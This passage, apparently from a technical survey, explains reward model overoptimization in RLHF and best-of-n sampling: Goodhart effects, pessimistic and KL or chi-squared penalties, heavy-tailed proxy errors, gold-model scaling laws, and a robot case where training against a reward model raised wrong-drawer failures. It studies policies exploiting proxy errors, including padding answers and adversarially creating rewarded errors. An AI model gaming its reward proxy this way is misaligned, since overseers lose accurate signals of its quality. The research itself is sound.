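*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case in which this is decisive. Four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the features imply that the fourth response's reward always equals the first's minus the second's. Of the n labeled comparisons, one is between the second and third responses, and the rest are between the first and second.

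The second response is worse than the third by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins their single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward ranks the first two responses above the rest, so the developer picks one of them instead of the fourth and loses at least 1. More data on the first pair doesn't help, because it doesn't show how that pair compares with the third response. The fitted reward predicts nearly all of the data well, yet Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at or above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

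Their pessimistic method takes every reward function that fits the data about as well as the best fit, and scores a policy by its lowest value under any of them. The first two responses get a large deduction because their level depends on one comparison. The fourth gets a small one. Although it never appears in the data, the data still cover it, because n − 1 comparisons estimate the difference that determines its reward. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

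This method needs an explicit set of plausible rewards, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Huang, Block and colleagues instead get pessimism from a chi-squared penalty. Their algorithm draws n responses, computes a threshold λ from the proxy's scores, and accepts responses at random with probability proportional to

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

A response's probability relative to the base policy therefore rises only linearly with its score, however rare the response is. With a well-chosen β, the regret is within a constant factor of the ideal limit. For any fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large n, so drawing more samples can't push performance below it. However, the best β depends on the same unknown quantities as the best n.

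Pessimism can also fail, or do more harm than good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case in which the data leave several rewards possible and every response is bad under at least one of them. Scoring each response by its lowest possible reward then gives them all zero, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds that the right amount of caution depends on how the proxy's scores are distributed near the top. When high scores are very rare, a cautious rule seldom picks the responses that have them, and best-of-n can do better.

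### Are the worst cases contrived?

These lower bounds come from worst-case examples, which place the proxy's errors exactly where optimization will push the policy. Real errors need not be there. Huang, Block and colleagues concede that their bounds may be conservative, because mean squared error may not be the best description of how a proxy fails.

Their experiments partly support this objection. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the base policy and ran best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers a program can check. With the smallest of four reward models as the proxy, accuracy fell 5.6% below the base policy's. With the largest, it rose by 13.1%, so thousands of draws did no visible harm. The pessimistic algorithm gained 0.9% and 12.4% with the same two reward models. It did better on average across all the tasks and reward models, but many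 of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the best β for it while leaving n fixed. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks make best-of-n look better, because the largest and average ratios are equal when the ideal policy spreads its probability evenly over correct answers.

Optimization searches for high proxy scores, and an overrated response has one by definition. In the one-in-a-thousand example, best-of-n picks the worthless response because the proxy scores it highest, even though nobody aims the policy at it. A proxy would be much safer if its errors were small, random and unrelated to what the policy can write, but average accuracy doesn't test whether they are.

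Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *CriticHack*, one they did not create deliberately. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

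Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The robot trained against Robometer still got better at its task, unlike in the collapse at n = 1,000, but optimization specifically increased the one kind of failure that Robometer couldn't detect.

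Luo and colleagues also predicted when the problem would occur. Under a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. On a block-stacking task, they used the untrained policy's attempts to predict in which of three arrangements training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two. So a developer who can sort a policy's failures into kinds can find some dangerous reward errors before training, but only those involving kinds of failure that already appear in the untrained policy's attempts.

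### What a KL limit restores and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues see their results as a reason for the usual penalty on moving away from the base policy. The protection a KL limit gives depends on how large the rare errors are.

An inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use for another purpose makes this precise. If the policy stays within K nats of the base policy, then for any positive number t,

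average error under π ≤ (K + log of the average of e^(t × error) under π₀) / t.

The average inside the logarithm gives large errors exponentially more weight. If large errors are rare enough to keep that average small, a KL limit restores a guarantee. Otherwise, the limit has to be very tight. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the base policy could write the worthless response up to 29% of the time. Best-of-10 has the same divergence but writes it 1% of the time, so KL divergence alone doesn't determine the risk. To guarantee a share below 1% for every policy within the limit, the developer would have to set K at about 0.014 nats.

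A limit of 0.014 nats would leave almost no room for improvement. Aouad and colleagues apply the inequality to the true reward and prove that, when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K). The same bound holds for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, where σ is 0.29. At 0.014 nats, even a policy trained on the true reward could raise its average only from 0.50 to about 0.55.

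A penalty is looser than a fixed limit, because a high enough score can pay for any distance. Suppose the proxy gives the worthless response a score of 1, 2 or 3, with everything else unchanged. Accuracy is 99.8% in all three cases, and best-of-n treats them identically. The table shows the optimal policies under a KL penalty and under Huang, Block and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, both with β = 0.2:

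| Proxy score of the worthless response | KL: share of responses | KL: true reward | Chi-squared: share of responses | Chi-squared: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.3% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.46 | 0.8% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The difference comes from how fast each penalty lets a response's probability grow. If scores span a range R, Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that a KL penalty can let a response's probability reach about e^(R/β) times its value under the base policy, while a chi-squared penalty holds it to about 1 + R/β times. With R = 3 and β = 0.2, these factors are 3.3 million and 16. They conclude that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and they construct a case in which every choice of β either follows the proxy too closely or changes the base policy too little. They propose a small change to direct preference optimization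 that adds a chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with, whereas a guarantee for the unmodified method requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce.

The stronger chi-squared penalty also applies to rare good responses. If the response that scores 3 were really worth 3, the policy's average reward would be 2.98 under the KL penalty but only 0.82 under the chi-squared penalty.

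## Why selecting on a proxy also selects its errors

A response can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The highest scores usually reflect both, so any method that favors high scores also favors responses that the proxy overrates.

Let m(s) be the average true reward of the base policy's possible responses with proxy score s. Best-of-n and the optimal policy under a KL penalty both treat responses with equal scores alike, so their average true reward is the average of m(s) over the scores of the responses they produce. More optimization raises those scores, which increases true reward only while m(s) is rising.

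### Independent, normally distributed errors

In the simplest model, the base policy's true rewards V follow a normal distribution, and the proxy adds independent normal noise Z, so the proxy score is V + Z. Measure everything from the base policy's average, so that V and Z both average zero. For normal variables, m(s) is the line that ordinary regression would fit. Its slope is the covariance of true reward and proxy score divided by the variance of the proxy score. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore Var(V), and

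m(s) = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues give this formula and prove that it also holds approximately for noise of any shape that stays within narrow bounds. The fraction is the share of a gain in proxy score that comes from true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response that scores 2 above average is worth only 1 above average, and the other 1 is error.

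The share is also ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy score and true reward. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages a(n), which is 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Choosing the best of n samples by true reward then raises true reward by an average of a(n) standard deviations. Choosing by proxy score raises the proxy score by a(n) of its own standard deviations, which are larger by a factor of 1/ρ, but only ρ² of that increase is an increase in true reward. Best-of-n with the proxy therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing by true reward, for any n. The same fraction applies to reinforcement learning within a fixed KL divergence.

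Accuracy also depends only on ρ. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in proxy score have correlation ρ, and the proxy is right when they have the same sign. Scale both to unit variance and picture them as the positions of one random point along two lines through the origin of a plane, where the point is equally likely to lie in any direction. A correlation of ρ means that the angle θ between the lines satisfies cos θ = ρ. The signs differ only if the point falls in one of two wedges of angle θ, which together cover θ/π of the plane. So

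accuracy = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen and colleagues use the same model but leave accuracy as an integral that they solve numerically. The formula above is its exact value.

| True accuracy | Share of achievable gain captured (ρ) | Share of proxy gain that is real (ρ²) | Draws the true reward needs to match the proxy's best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 21% | 9 |
| 75% | 71% | 50% | 56 |
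| 90% | 95% | 90% | about 580 |

A proxy with 65% accuracy wastes most of its draws, but one with 90% accuracy loses very little. If real errors were like this, developers could work out the loss from the accuracy alone.

Because m(s) is a rising straight line, true reward never falls in this model, however hard the proxy is optimized, even if accuracy is barely above 50%. Gao and colleagues did see gold reward fall as the proxy score rose, and they conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is going on. Wen and colleagues also found outliers that the straight-line model doesn't explain. Best-of-n hardly ever lowered gold reward with one gold reward model, but with another, gold reward declined for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracies were similar.

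### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four versions of the law, expanding on Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The regressional effect is the one in the normal model, and it occurs even when all the model's assumptions hold. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is probably not the tallest. According to the post, this effect is the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice in expectation, but its true value will usually be lower than its score. A second proxy with independent errors can estimate how good the chosen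 option is without the bias from selection.

Extremal effects break the assumption that one line describes all responses. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled at the game. A proxy may leave out terms that hardly matter in ordinary cases but dominate at the extremes. The relation between the proxy and quality may also change beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for the gauge. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect extremal effects to explain most of the falls they saw.

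*Goodhart Taxonomy* also shows how a small change to the normal model can make m(s) fall at high scores. For example, suppose true reward and proxy score each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, but no response exists for which their squares add up to more than 16. This rules out only about 0.2% of responses and leaves accuracy near 75%. m(s) still rises up to a score of about 3, where it reaches 1.8. It then falls to 0 at a score of 4, because a response can score 4 only if its true reward is 0. Best-of-n would need millions of draws to lose half of its gain, so extremal effects of this kind only matter under very strong optimization.

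Causal effects arise when the optimizer changes what produces a high score. In the post's example, someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. This breaks the assumption that optimization only selects among responses that already occur. Suppose long answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. Best-of-n picks from the base policy's answers, so a long one is still likely to be informative, but reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad its answers. Gao and colleagues use "causal" for both cases and expect the result to look like the regressional effect. Under the original definition, the effect doesn't occur in best-of-n, because best-of-n only samples.

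The adversarial effect requires an agent that knows about the proxy and has different goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent creates errors where they will be rewarded, so the errors are no longer set before optimization starts. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

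### Errors with heavy tails

Independent noise can cause a fall without any of the last three effects if extreme errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower value of the goal.

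This happens because when two independent normal variables have a large sum, both are usually fairly large, whereas a large sum involving a power-law variable usually comes from a single extreme value. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails. Then the expected true reward m(s) is 1.0 at a score of 3, 0.83 at 5, 0.40 at 10 and 0.04 at 100. A score of 100 is almost always due to a large error, so it provides almost no information about the response's quality.

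Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. If proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

For example, suppose the base policy's proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains 1.5 in average proxy score at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in a million responses, it gains the same amount at 0.00003 nats. If the true reward has light tails, such a small change in the policy can't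 improve it much, even though the average proxy score rises substantially. With normally distributed scores, the same average gain requires more KL divergence when it comes from rarer, higher scores. Scoring 10 standard deviations above average in a tenth of responses would require about 5 nats, for an average gain of about 1 standard deviation.

Light-tailed independent noise is much less dangerous. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response with true reward V and noise Z by e^(V/β) × e^(Z/β). Since Z is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward and cancels out. The policy's expected true reward is therefore the same as it would be without noise at that β, although the policy moves further from the base policy. This argument requires the average of e^(Z/β) to be finite, and for heavy-tailed noise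 it is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the noise is light-tailed and independent and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case is realistic. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked normally distributed except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous, but language models don't write random tokens.

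They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A better search might find worse cases, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed, but none of these results resemble the power-law example.

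### Errors that depend on the true reward

True reward shouldn't fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier tails than the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors that depend on true reward can make m(s), the average true reward at score s, fall as the score rises, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. True reward is standard normal. The proxy scores responses correctly if their true reward is above 1 or below -1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. m(s) peaks at 0.91 for a score of 1.7, then drops to 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. Responses with a true reward of 4 are so rare that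 a score of 4 nearly always belongs to a response from the noisy middle range with a large positive error. At extreme scores, m(s) rises slowly towards 1, the top of that range, but never exceeds it (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0).

The spread of the errors therefore matters, especially whether it is larger for mediocre responses than for excellent ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* for tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, m(s) is the chance that an answer with score s is correct. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

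Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). With few draws, the means matter most. Going from one draw to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which for normal scores means that μ_c is above μ_w. With many draws, the spread matters most, because it multiplies a term that keeps growing. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

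n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Take a base policy that is right half the time. Its correct answers score 1.5 higher on average than its wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The proxy ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 80% of the time. The turnover formula gives n* = 90, and the actual results are:

| n | Best-of-n returns a correct answer |
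|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 90 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 28% |

If the two spreads are swapped, the proxy still ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, but best-of-1,000 selection is now right almost every time, so pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish the two proxies.

The table also shows that n* is a rough guide. The success rate peaks at around n = 10 and is already falling by n* = 90. Yano and colleagues say that the formula marks approximately where the two maxima meet, which need not be the best n. The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would jump from 90 to about 66 million, while pairwise accuracy would rise only from 80% to 83%.

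To look for this pattern in real scores, Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering math, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores often had larger variance, so the conditions for a rise and fall seem to be common. Because real scores aren't exactly normal, variance is only indirect evidence about the extreme scores that determine which response best-of-n selects.

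They also turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores for a prompt and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops after at least 32 draws, once the lower-mean distribution has the larger spread and n has passed the estimated turnover. They tested it on the reward model with the most frequent falls. The rule beat plain best-of-n on the problems where success would otherwise decline, and used fewer draws. It didn't improve accuracy on the remaining problems. The rule could fail badly if wrong answers scored higher on average, because it would mistake them for the correct ones.

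The overall distribution of scores doesn't show which kind of answer gets most of the highest scores. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving even when the overall distribution has a heavy tail, if that tail consists of correct answers. Researchers also use the term "heavy tail" differently. Hsu and colleagues use it to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues mean that a few responses have enormous scores.

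### Errors at the top of the ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out in *Chasing the Tail* how much each part of the ranking matters under a KL penalty. They assume that the base policy's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the proxy score is some function f of the true reward, and that the proxy scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy's only possible error is then to put responses in the wrong order. Their theorem gives the optimal policy's average true reward as

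∫₀¹ f⁻¹(s) · e^(s/β) ds / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(s) is the true reward of the response that scores s. The KL divergence doesn't depend on f, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed. It is 1.30 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.91 nats at β = 0.02.

The exponential factor gives responses at the top of the proxy's ranking far more weight than the rest. At β = 0.1, a response with a score of 1 gets 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0. The policy draws 86% of its responses from the top fifth of the ranking and 0.03% from the bottom fifth.

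The next table applies the formula to five proxies. The proxies that reverse the order of the top or bottom 20% of responses misorder a pair only when both responses fall in that 20%, which happens 4% of the time.

| Proxy | Accuracy | True reward at β = 0.1 | True reward at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Bottom 20% reversed | 96% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% reversed | 96% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
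| Worst 2% moved to the top | 96% | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 19% | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Reversing the bottom fifth has almost no effect on true reward, while reversing the top fifth lowers it by 0.05 at the stronger penalty and 0.16 at the weaker one. With the top fifth reversed, true reward falls slightly as the penalty weakens, but it can't fall below 0.8 because every response in the top fifth is good. In the normal model, by contrast, a proxy with 96% accuracy would lose less than 1% of the achievable gain.

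The last proxy misorders most pairs but ranks the best tenth of responses correctly. At β = 0.02, the policy trained on it produces almost only responses from that tenth, and does much better than the policy trained on the proxy with the top fifth reversed. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that correctly ranking only the best 10% is enough to approach the optimum at a moderate KL divergence.

They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the "high-reward region". This has to mean high proxy reward, because the fourth proxy misjudges only the very worst responses and orders the rest correctly, yet does by far the most damage at the weaker penalty, much as in the one-in-a-thousand example. A developer who checked the proxy only on excellent responses would miss this error.

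The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the proxy score is a function of true reward, so two equally good responses must always get the same score. Even the simple normal model violates this. Gao and colleagues give example answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "a sponge" has a gold score of 0.48 and a proxy score of 0.23, while an answer about potholes has a similar gold score of 0.55 but a proxy score of 0.95. A jagged enough function could fit both points, but it would scatter similarly good responses across the whole ranking, and it would no longer make sense to speak of an error in one region.

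The formula doesn't need this assumption. The optimal policy reweights responses with equal scores by the same factor, so we can replace f⁻¹(s) with m(s), the average true reward at that score. The exponential weights and the KL divergence stay the same. The policy's quality therefore depends on how good the responses the proxy scores highest are on average, whether the errors come from noise or from a systematic reversal.

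Zhang and colleagues partly tested the theorem by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria that another model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, then refined them by comparing two responses to the same prompt, both from either a good model or a better one. Its judgments also served as the ground truth. Comparing good responses raised the rubrics' accuracy from 66.2% to 67.9% on weak responses and from 40.3% to 42.2% on strong ones. Comparing better responses raised it less on weak responses, to 66.7%, but more on strong ones, to 45.8%. (Accuracy is below 50% partly because ties count as errors.) The second set of rubrics produced the better policy, as the theorem predicts. That policy beat a stronger reference model in 36.8% of general comparisons, against 33.5% for the policy trained with the first set, and also did better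 on health and finance questions.

Accuracy on strong responses doesn't exactly track policy quality. With four pairs of better responses, this accuracy reached 49.2%. Drawing those pairs from a wider range of models lowered it to 47.9%, but the resulting policy won slightly more often in all three areas. The strong test responses also came from a different model, Qwen3-8B, so they may not resemble those the trained policy learned to write.

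## How true reward changes with optimization effort and preference data

If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, harder optimization would never lower true reward. Other kinds of error make true reward rise to a peak and then fall. To find out what happens with real reward models, researchers have to measure true reward many times as optimization gets stronger. Human labels cost too much for this, because the effects are small and each measurement needs many labels. Most experiments therefore use another reward model instead of people to measure true reward.

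### A reward model in place of people

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a large reward model, freeze it and define its scores as the true reward. This is the gold reward model.
2. The base policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as the winner.
3. The researchers train proxies on these labels, without access to the gold scores.
4. They optimize a policy against a proxy and score its responses with the gold model at each level of optimization.

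*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the proxy should also be too small to copy the gold model exactly.

Gao and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and they held back 10% for validation. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the base policy's average.

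Researchers reuse one large pool of responses because drawing new ones for every value of n would be wasteful. Suppose the pool for a prompt contains N responses, ranked from lowest to highest proxy score. The i-th response has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the average gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N.

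Lambert describes a check that doesn't require a gold model: splitting one preference dataset in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimizing a policy against one reward model while measuring with the other. This can reveal errors caused by the particular sample of pairs in one half, but not a bias present throughout the labels, because both reward models will learn it.

### Two curves with a peak

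Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found a different formula for each way of optimizing:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They fitted α and β separately for each method. Early in optimization, α mostly determines how fast gold reward rises, while β determines how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse. With normally distributed noise, β would be close to zero for best-of-n.

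The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that d. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at e times the peak's d for reinforcement learning, which are 4 and 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, respectively.

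The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed by best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4.0 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
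| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |

With these coefficients, best-of-1,000 gives slightly lower true reward than best-of-147 and requires about seven times as many samples. The peak is broad, so stopping somewhat too early or too late lowers true reward only a little.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran best-of-60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say that it probably fails there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Its peak is also very sensitive to β, so a small error in the fit can badly misplace the peak. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from 55 nats to about 400.

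Training without a separate reward model gives a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization and two related methods. They had no gold model, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With looser KL limits, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

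### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant and let only β fall as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α unchanged doubles the height of the peak and moves it to four times the KL divergence.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers tested only these two policy sizes.

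More preference data also raised gold reward, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Averaged over proxy sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and didn't improve gold reward, so the proxies needed new comparisons, not just more training steps. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to cross the threshold, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Above the threshold, they found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

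Gao and colleagues also asked whether validation loss alone could predict how well a proxy withstands optimization. If so, a small proxy trained on many comparisons and a large one trained on few would give the same gold reward whenever their losses matched. They plotted validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. The test conditions were favorable, since all the proxies belonged to one family of models, the labels had no noise, and the validation pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Proxies that differ only in size and data may improve on ordinary and extreme responses together, in which case an average over ordinary responses is a good guide to both. The one-in-a-thousand example above shows that this isn't guaranteed.

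Data can also help by arriving later. Suppose a developer divides a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If every stage follows the same formula, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new labels therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. In the example above, two stages would raise gold reward at 55 nats from 1.48 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The formula must fail for large enough k.

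### Why KL divergence does not compare optimizers

At a KL divergence of 10 nats in the table, best-of-n is well past its peak and reinforcement learning is still improving. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

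A policy can change its wording in ways that neither the proxy nor the gold model scores differently, which raises the KL divergence and leaves both rewards unchanged. A small, targeted change can also greatly alter behavior at a low KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but a value such as 5 nats corresponds to different amounts of optimization in different methods.

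The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reaches a higher gold peak.

Sources disagree about whether a KL penalty improves this tradeoff. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings, so neither claim is safe to generalize.

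### Curves without a peak

True reward does not always rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four ways it can change as n grows in best-of-n: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. For tasks with checkable answers, Yano and colleagues derive the same four patterns from the distributions of proxy scores for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, best-of-n first gets worse and then improves.

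Two learned verifiers, which score solutions to math problems, show how much the choice of proxy matters. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that on Gaokao2023, a set of exam problems, accuracy between 32 and 128 draws rose from 50.9% to 54.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and fell from 43.1% to 39.3% with Math-Shepherd. On the easier GSM8K problems, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point with either verifier. Differences this small could partly be due to chance, but a developer who assumed that accuracy always peaks at the same number of draws would be wrong about at least one of these verifiers.

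### A joint limit from data and KL divergence

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of preference data should affect the amount of optimization. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that the two are connected because optimizing a reward fitted to limited data can lower the true reward, even though unlimited data would recover it. In an extreme case, the proxy has a separate score for every response. If a response has won its only comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so it has no finite best score.

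In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that covers both quantities. The gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain.

They derive the law from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M compared pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The base policy also ignores reward, so it earns the average. For any policy that uses the data and stays within K nats of the base policy, they prove that

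gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

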